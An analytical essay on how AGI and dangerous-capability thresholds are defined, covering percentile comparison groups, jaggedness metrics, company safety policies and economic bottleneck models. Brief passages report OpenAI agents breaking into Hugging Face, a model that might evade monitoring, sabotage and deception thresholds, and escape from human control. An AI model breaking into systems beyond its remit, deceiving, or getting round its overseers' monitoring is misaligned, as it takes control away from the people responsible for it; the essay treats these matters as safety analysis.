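A percentile means little without a named comparison group. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a system does better than half of those who can. The system is at the 50th percentile of programmers but at about the 95th percentile of all adults. Even among skilled people, the choice of group can change the result. On the bar exam, GPT-4 reached the Competent level when compared with first-time candidates but fell just short when compared with those who passed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that definitions of this kind seem to succeed only because someone picks a favourable group without saying so.

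Researchers at the same company don't always compare AI with the same group of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg also co-wrote, defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. But Competent AGI is based on the median of skilled adults, which is a far higher bar on specialised tasks, because the median adult can't read an X-ray or draft a contract.

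Comparing a system with a different skilled group on every task also sets a standard that no individual could meet. Nobody can do the jobs of a radiologist, a tax accountant and a translator as well as a typical member of each profession. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by testing abilities that well-educated individuals often have, instead of everyone's combined expertise. They call their target human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Comparing a system with skilled adults makes more sense for asking whether it could replace workers, because an employer compares it with people who already do the job.

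### Above the median on everything

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as its comparison group throughout. It divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

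Evaluators would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then report, for each faculty, the percentage of people a system outperforms. The framework has no total score, but it describes some profiles as milestones. A system below the median on any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median on all ten faculties matches "at least 50% of the human sample". This second milestone is a conjunctive rule with ten cutoffs.

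Few people would pass a test that required them to be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on each, and so a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing.

Mental abilities tend to go together, so suppose that scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the average for human mental tests. Each of a person's scores, measured from the median, can then be written as the sum of a shared part S and a separate part Tᵢ, all independent and equally spread around zero. The person is above the median on faculty i when S + Tᵢ > 0, or Tᵢ > −S. To be above the median on all ten, −S must be smaller than all ten separate parts. Since −S and the ten separate parts are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance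 of being above the median on all ten is 1 in 11.

−S is also equally likely to take any other place among the eleven values, so every number of faculties above the median, from none to ten, has the same probability, which makes "all" easy to compare with "most".

| Faculties above the median | People who pass, correlation 0.5 | People who pass, unrelated faculties |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 5 in 11 (45%) | 38% |
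| At least 8 of 10 | 3 in 11 (27%) | 5.5% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 2 in 11 (18%) | 1.1% |
| All 10 | 1 in 11 (9%) | 0.1% |

Even if the faculties correlated at 0.8, fewer than one person in four would be above the median on all ten.

The claim about matching 50 percent of the sample is therefore true of each faculty separately but not of all the faculties together. A system just above the median on every faculty would beat only 1 person in 11 on all of them. Another 1 in 11 would beat the system on all of them, and everyone else would be better on some faculties and worse on others. A similar claim in the framework is that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone. This claim is more accurate, because at most one person in ten can be in the top 1 percent on at least one of them.

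### Can most people fail a test of human-level ability?

It seems odd to call a test human-level if ten out of eleven educated adults would fail it. By the framework's standard, those ten would all have significant cognitive weaknesses. *The Relativity of AGI* goes further, arguing that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, since they routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

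Demanding typical ability in everything still makes practical sense, because a company can give its planning to a good planner and its negotiations to someone with social skills, but a developer may sell one AI system for both jobs. The milestone is a sensible standard for a product that has to fill any role. But it doesn't describe a typical person, and a system that falls short on one or two faculties may be no more uneven than most of its users.

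A fairer test would compare a system's weakest faculty with people's weakest faculties. If faculties correlate at 0.5, about half of all people have at least one below the 14th percentile, so a system whose lowest faculty was at the 14th percentile would have about as deep a weakness as a typical adult. This test isn't enough by itself, because a system at the 14th percentile on everything would also pass, but evaluators could also require a typical average.

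Nobody can apply any of these tests properly yet. When Google announced the framework, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). A conjunctive rule needs a reliable test of every faculty, because one missing score can leave the result undecided.

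### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a system is. They first convert its score x on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations σ above or below the human average μ. They then cap the result at a limit C, for example 3, so that one extraordinary score can't dominate:

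z = (x − μ) / σ, but never above C or below −C

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a system's capped z-scores. It is zero for a system that has the same capped z-score on every task, whether that score is above or below people's. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two of Google's models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

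| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 points (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 points (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. J fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, where the older one was weak. People are uneven too, but less so. If their scores on two tasks correlated at 0.5, their average J would be about 0.4.

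Morris and colleagues offer this only as a worked example, and the figures depend heavily on the comparison groups. The mathematics scores compare the models with people skilled enough to enter AIME, while the puzzle scores compare them with a more ordinary sample. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so if they were the comparison group for mathematics, both models would reach the cap of 3 there and J would fall from 2.01 to 1.26.

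The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47. So J tends to fall as models approach full marks, whether or not their underlying abilities are becoming more even. J would also have fallen if Gemini had got worse at mathematics.

### Is a floor the same as "most"?

Morris and colleagues also reinterpret the levels of AGI. They treat a system's level as its capability floor, with its strengths as spikes above that floor. They think a system with a low floor and tall spikes could still transform society. On the two tasks in the example, the floor rose from a z-score of −1.02 to 0.47. This change is easier to interpret than the change in J because the floor can rise only if performance on the weakest task improves.

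Taken literally, a system's floor is its lowest score, so a floor rule is stricter than a "most tasks" rule. Jagged's lowest score is at the 5th percentile, so it is Emerging at best under the floor rule, but Expert if "most" means 51 percent of tasks. *Levels of AGI* combines the two ideas by describing its rule as the minimum performance over most tasks. An evaluator drops the permitted share of a system's worst results and rates the system by the lowest remaining one. Dropping nothing gives the floor, dropping 5 percent gives a strict version of "most", and dropping just under half gives the weakest.

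The share of lowest scores that a definition should ignore depends on how many tasks it covers. Adding a task can lower the minimum score but never raise it, and almost anyone would have a minimum near zero across thousands of tasks. Judging a system by its minimum score therefore suits a short list of essential abilities, while a long list of ordinary tasks needs some allowance for failures.

Each of the ten faculties covers many tasks, and the framework doesn't specify how to combine scores on those tasks. If evaluators averaged the scores within perception, excellent reading could make up for poor hearing before they applied the cutoff, much as strengths offset weaknesses within each Step of the American medical exams.

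### Grading breadth as well as performance

*Levels of AGI* grades performance but keeps the breadth requirement fixed at "most" tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth instead, because they think generality comes in degrees.

| Grade | Tasks the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | None | |
| G.1 | One task | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
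| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

These grades separate "most" from "all", which a single threshold for AGI doesn't. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they require superhuman ability on "virtually all" tasks for superintelligence. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

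But G.4 covers systems from just over half of the domains to just short of all of them, the range where people disagree about the strongest systems. The grades also barely reflect quality. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, although Claude was the more capable model.

Developers could report both dimensions by giving the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. Jagged is at least Competent on 85 percent of tasks, at least Expert on 55 percent and at least Exceptional on 30 percent. Readers could then apply their own meaning of "most". Similar figures for Astra, on an agreed list of tasks, would show whether Brockman and Legg disagree about what Astra can do or about how much AGI requires.

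## Is one superhuman ability enough for transformative impact?

OpenAI could decide how to release Astra without settling whether it was AGI. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Weaknesses in Astra's other abilities could not have offset that skill.

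According to the disjunctive position, some outcomes depend on a system's highest peaks and not on its average or its floor. One such outcome may be transformative impact, meaning a change to society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, or a harm of comparable size. Suppose each ability on a short list has a cutoff cᵢ, above which it could bring about that outcome by itself. A system then has the potential for transformative impact if

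xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least one ability i on the list

Superhuman skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for transformative impact under this rule. Chess programs beat every human player but have changed little outside chess, and no one lists chess among the abilities that would be transformative on their own. An AI only as good as an ordinary research engineer could matter far more if a company can run a million copies of it.

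### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six strategic tasks: improving one's own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system that excels at one of them has what he calls a superpower, and could use it to gain others. For example, a system that excels at hacking could steal computing power and use it to improve its other abilities.

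Bostrom thought that building a machine with even one superpower would probably require solving general intelligence, although he could imagine a specialised engineering system that could do nothing else. The best hacking models of 2026 partly support his view, since they are general-purpose systems that also write, reason and program.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the ten-domain AGI score, list systems that could arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and another that could wage cyberwar. They add that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects, so a low total doesn't guarantee a small impact.

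### Thresholds in company safety policies

The largest AI companies use a disjunctive rule to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
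| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as a good mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High in any of the three categories needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI doesn't average the three, so a model's weakness in biology doesn't offset its hacking ability.

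The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, each with its own safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that could commit serious sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. It requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and deception, so a system could reach it without being superhuman at anything.

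Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts by identifying dangerous capability levels. On its *Frontier Safety* page, the company promises plans for reducing severe risks when a model reaches those levels. Most companies' policies describe such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

If one dangerous ability is enough to restrict a model, the model can be cleared only when every such ability is below its threshold. Driving examiners likewise pass only learners who make no serious faults. An earlier, 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the lower standard of safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

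The rule covers only the abilities on the list. OpenAI adds an ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it didn't meet all five criteria, although social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six tasks.

The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them alone.

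These policies are evidence that companies think one ability can justify safeguards. That is a weaker claim than the disjunctive position. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm on that scale would be a disaster, but its impact would be much smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

### Why warnings and praise need different rules

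One argument for restricting a model because of a single dangerous ability is that weakness in one area usually gives no protection against harm in another. For example, a model that can't keep a musical beat can do as much damage to a power grid as one that can.

The other is that missing a danger can cost far more than raising a false alarm. Suppose that restricting a safe model costs F, releasing a dangerous one costs M, and the model has a probability p of being dangerous. Restricting it has the lower expected cost when

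p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 percent.

Neither argument applies to praise, such as calling a system generally intelligent. Wrongly applying or withholding that label may mislead buyers and investors, so a 1 percent chance that it is correct doesn't justify applying it. Generality also means breadth, which one superhuman ability can't establish.

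The argument from costs supports low cutoffs more directly than it supports judging each ability separately. Suppose a company restricts any model whose chance of causing a disaster is above 1 percent on any one of four routes. This rule restricts a model with a 1.1 percent risk on one route and none on the others, but it allows a model with a 0.9 percent risk on every route, whose total risk is about 3.6 percent if the routes are independent. A company can avoid this by also estimating the overall risk, as Anthropic requires in its regular risk reports.

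Abilities can also make each other more dangerous. OpenAI warns that a model with High hacking ability that could also work independently for long periods might get around the monitoring the company uses to track every other risk.

### The price of false alarms

The more abilities a company tests, the more likely a safe model is to fail at least one test by chance, as in an exam with a cutoff for every part. The table assumes each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the tests' errors are independent. The last two columns show what happens if the company raises the alarm threshold on every test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. They assume a model with the dangerous ability scores 2.5 standard deviations higher on average than one without it.

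| Abilities tested | Chance of at least one false alarm | Rate per test needed for 5% overall | Dangerous abilities caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 47% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% | 38% |

Retesting works better than raising the threshold for an alarm. If the company keeps the original tests and follows any alarm with an equally accurate second test whose errors are independent, the overall false-alarm rate for ten abilities is 2.5 percent and the tests catch 65 percent of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework similarly starts with automated tests, followed by expert "deep dives" when the results are unclear.

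Astra went through both stages. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. In later expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating.

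Acting on the first, uncertain result delayed work and required extra computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18, and monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checked. OpenAI also delayed its largest training run until August 28, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

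A false alarm also harms other people. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The harm from a false alarm, F, therefore includes attacks that better-equipped defenders would have prevented. This makes the case for a very low cutoff weaker in hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skill, than in areas where an ability has few defensive uses.

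### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

The research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

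An attacker needs both a flaw and a way to exploit it, but better exploitation is dangerous even without better discovery. Attackers already have flaws to work with, because many organisations are slow to fix flaws that are public knowledge. Suppose a criminal group knows of ten flaws a month and can turn one in ten into a working attack. A model that raises the share to five in ten gives the group five attacks a month instead of one, even if it never finds a flaw itself. So the lack of better discovery doesn't show that Anthropic overreacted.

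Anthropic's decision therefore looks reasonable even if Epoch AI's more cautious reading is right. The restriction was also fairly short and partial. Defenders had access from the start, and in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy is specifically about hacking, so a company that restricted models only for the abilities on such a list could have released Mythos to everyone.

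### How many abilities does one dangerous act need?

The Mythos case exposes a difficulty for the disjunctive position. A single ability in a safety policy is usually a combination of several, and each may be necessary. OpenAI tests models on five stages in the creation of a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and someone who fails at any stage fails altogether. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that company policies are designed to detect spikes in ability, but complex catastrophic acts rarely rely on one narrow skill.

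Under these policies, any one dangerous ability triggers safeguards, which is a disjunctive rule. But a model has that ability only if it can do everything the dangerous act requires, which is a conjunctive rule. On this view, a single superhuman skill would not be enough by itself.

But an AI system rarely acts alone, and people can supply what it lacks. Suppose an act has five stages, and at each stage a person working with an AI does as well as the better of the two. Their chance of success is then

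max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(h₅, a₅)

where h is the person's chance of completing a stage and a is the AI's. The table compares two imaginary systems. The specialist AI has a 90 percent chance at the fifth stage and none at the others, while the broad AI has a 50 percent chance at every stage.

| Who is acting | Without AI | With the specialist AI | With the broad AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (10% at every stage) | 0.001% | 0.009% | 3% |
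| Skilled team (90% at four stages, 2% at the fifth) | 1.3% | 59% | 33% |
| No person | | 0% | 3% |

The specialist AI is almost useless to a novice, who still fails at the other four stages. But it is the more dangerous of the two systems for a team that lacks only the fifth skill. A peak ability therefore matters only if it supplies a skill that the AI's users lack. If the specialist AI's peak were at a stage the team already handled well, the team's chance would stay at 1.3 percent.

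Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons match this pattern. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, who need help with many things. The one for new weapons concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. A model with one extraordinary skill could plausibly reach the second threshold without reaching the first.

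A company that tests only what a model can do unaided would score the specialist AI zero. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related worry about OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. The threshold requires the model to automate attacks, but a model might make human hackers far more productive well before it could replace them.

However, people can't always supply what a model lacks. OpenAI notes that making a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which remain hard to get no matter how much a model knows about physics. When an outcome is limited by resources like these rather than by the model's abilities, no superhuman ability is enough to bring it about.

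### Peaks above a floor

Morris and colleagues think that very high ability in some areas could transform society before AGI arrives, but they expect much less impact if a system's weakest abilities stay at the Emerging level. Even brilliant mathematical reasoning may achieve little without some minimum of memory or planning. They leave open whether a system with the right strengths and no ability below the Competent level could bring about changes that people had expected only from more advanced systems.

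As a rule, this requires two things at once:

xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least one ability i, and xⱼ ≥ f for every ability j

where f is the minimum level for the floor. They also expect a rising floor to give early warning of new peaks, because broad competence makes specialised abilities easier to develop.

Morris and colleagues offer no data for this hypothesis. It makes more sense if the floor covers only a short list of abilities that a particular outcome requires. Memory, planning and tool use would appear on most such lists, which would explain why improving them could make several outcomes possible at about the same time.

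The floor matters most when no person is involved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may pose less risk of escaping human control because it still depends on people to make up for its weaknesses, as the specialist AI does in the bottom row of the table. But some weaknesses increase the danger. A model with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense may pursue a badly worded goal without anticipating the consequences, and a model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it is easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. A rule that treats every low score as a limit on impact would wrongly count these weaknesses as making the models less dangerous.

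Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing how often models complete a whole attack when they have equal scores for exploiting flaws but different scores for planning and memory. Astra's results suggest that models have already passed whatever minimum is necessary for at least some attacks. In one test, Astra combined several flaws to escape a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

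## Can missing abilities cancel the economic effect of strong ones?

An AI system that is good at hacking can do great harm even if it is bad at most other things. A missing ability could matter much more in producing goods or discoveries, which usually takes many kinds of work. Economists have studied the effect of such gaps for decades, and they face the same choice between compensatory and noncompensatory rules as anyone combining test scores.

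### Production as an average

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = (s₁x₁ᵖ + s₂x₂ᵖ + … + sₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Y is total output, x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each task done, and the weights s add up to 1. This is a weighted power mean, and p determines how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). If the elasticity is 2 and one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about 2 percent more of it relative to the other. Economists call tasks with an elasticity below 1 complements.

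Suppose productivity on every task starts at 1, and AI makes it unlimited on half of them. With p = −1, each task contributes s/x to the sum, so the contributions of the unlimited tasks shrink to zero. Output is then Y = 1/(0.5 × 1) = 2, which is only double the starting level. Unlimited productivity on 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 10, and on 99 percent by 100.

| p | Elasticity | 100 times the productivity on half the tasks | Unlimited on half | Unlimited on 90% | Unlimited on 99% |
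|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 50.5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| −1 | 1/2 | 2.0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| −2 | 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| towards −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When p is below 0, the tasks that haven't improved limit output. With p = −1, maximum output rises by only 8 as the automated share of tasks goes from 50 to 90 percent, but by 90 as it goes from 90 to 99 percent. Missing abilities can therefore delay a transformation for a long time without preventing it. A small economic effect from today's AI is weak evidence about the effect of automating the last few tasks.

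### The weak-link view

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and output depends on the product of the qualities. Ten tasks with a quality of 0.99 give a product of 0.90. If one falls to 0.5, the product drops to 0.46, and perfect work on the other nine would only raise it to 0.5. Test theorists use the same kind of product for questions that need several abilities, and call it noncompensatory.

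Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a related argument to AI in 2017. Using the production formula above with an elasticity below 1, they argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks people or machines do well. As an activity becomes more productive, its price falls and spending moves to other activities. For example, farmers became much more productive, and farming shrank to about 1 percent of the US economy.

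Charles Jones has since argued that such weak links could hold back AI's effect on growth for a long time, even if the effect is eventually very large. With p = −1, total output would rise by only about 2 percent if an activity that makes up 2 percent of the economy became free and unlimited.

### Ways around a weak link

The figures for p = −1 assume that nobody changes jobs. Suppose ten workers each do one of ten equally important tasks, and AI takes over nine of them with unlimited productivity. If the nine displaced workers leave, total output rises tenfold. If they all join the tenth task and do it as well as the person already there, that task's output rises tenfold and total output rises a hundredfold. Under the strictest rule, where the scarcest task sets total output, there would be no gain if the nine workers left, but a tenfold gain if they joined the tenth task. The gain from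 moving workers is smaller if the tenth task needs rare skills or a laboratory that has room for only one person.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add this movement of workers to Kremer's model. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. For example, suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities.

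| Tasks done by a machine of quality 2 | Hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| One | 4.5 | 4.5 × 4.5 × 2 = 40.5 |
| Two | 9 | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |
| All three | | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The machine does every task worse than the worker did, yet using it for one of the three tasks raises output by half. Using it for all three would sharply reduce output. An index that adds up the tasks a machine can do would rate this job as completely exposed to automation, although the firm does best by keeping the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, such indexes overstate how many people AI will displace. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

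Firms can also reorganise the tasks themselves. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of necessary steps and let the firm give several neighbouring steps to AI as a chain. The firm may then give AI a step that people do better. Suppose AI is good at the first and third steps, and a person needs 10 minutes for the second. If passing the work from the AI to the person and back takes another 10 minutes, and correcting the AI's version of the second step takes 15, the firm saves time by leaving all three steps to the AI. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in existing patterns of automation, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

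These replies weaken the argument that one missing ability cancels the rest, but they don't remove the ceiling. Someone or something still has to do the remaining work, and the chain helps only if the AI can do the weak step tolerably well.

### AI research at Anthropic

AI research needs at least two inputs, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. AI assistance directly adds only labour, so the speed of progress at an AI company is a useful test of how much one input can do without the other.

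For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

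According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, this large gap in the models' abilities did not cancel their strengths, presumably because Anthropic's researchers filled it.

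In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must have become. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use it. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine with p = 0, so research output is the square root of their product. Labour must therefore increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten, close to the informal figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff.

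The answer depends heavily on p. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour and experiment compute had equal weights.

| Change in inputs | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 times the labour, twice the compute | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 times the labour, 10 times the compute | 10 | 10 |

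With p = −1 and fixed experiment compute, no amount of labour could more than double research output, so algorithms could not improve three times as fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes an even stronger assumption. In this 2025 model, the rate at which algorithms improve is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and E is experiment compute. Researchers' labour doesn't appear at all, so making researchers ten times faster would change nothing. METR's 80 percent figure is evidence against that assumption.

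It is weaker evidence against p = −1, because Anthropic's experiment compute may have grown too. METR was confident only that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The estimate uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs quadrupled, the increase in labour would multiply progress by about 2.1 and the increase in compute by about 1.9.

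Stronger complementarity makes it harder to divide the credit between the inputs. With p = −1, increasing either input alone tenfold multiplies output by only 1.8, while increasing both tenfold multiplies it by 10, so most of the gain comes from increasing them together. One could also credit AI with the extra compute if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made the researchers more productive.

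### Untested ideas in other sciences

Experiments in biology or chemistry often need physical equipment and months of waiting, so there is more reason to expect a bottleneck there. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, which fits the reply that workers move to the remaining tasks. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking results.

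Discoveries may be speeding up even if the backlog of untested ideas is growing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month. Before AI, it had ten to test each month, and one was right. AI now generates 100 a month, and the scientists test the ten most promising. If two of those are right, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries while its backlog grows by 90 a month. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions, and some scientists probably had growing backlogs before they used AI.

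How scientists use AI also fits the idea of a bottleneck. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to ask for a correction or check, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Even so, 98 percent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is compatible with a bottleneck, since faster reading helps somewhat even if experiments take as long as before.

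### Two forecasts

Two researchers disagree about how much the bottlenecks matter in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode published on November 27. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI would improve itself enormously using a roughly fixed pool of compute and real-world data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thought AI companies would probably fully automate their research in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

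Erdil doubts that better AI can substitute for the other inputs well enough to keep making progress while they stay fixed. Kokotajlo relies more on AI gaining the abilities it lacks. For example, current models need far more data than people do to learn something, and Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove such weaknesses fairly quickly.

AI research differs from most work because it can produce abilities that AI lacks. A system that excels at AI research might find a way to give its successors a better memory, whereas a system that excels at writing software won't learn to perform surgery by writing more of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. Patel nevertheless expects automated research to produce AI that matches the best experts in every field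 by 2030, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Both views can be right if these weaknesses limit AI less in AI research than in ordinary jobs.

METR's public findings can't settle the disagreement. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the details. The finding also covers only one year, which is short compared with the 13 years between 2027 and 2040.

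### How to tell strong complementarity from weak

The most direct test would be to give some research teams much better AI while holding their experiment compute fixed. If p is about 0, increasing labour from 10 to 100 times the baseline should roughly triple their output. If p is about −1, the same increase should raise output by less than 10%. A company could also give other teams more compute and the same AI. If those teams gain far more, compute is the bottleneck. Laboratories could similarly compare better AI with more capacity for experiments, counting confirmed discoveries instead of hypotheses.

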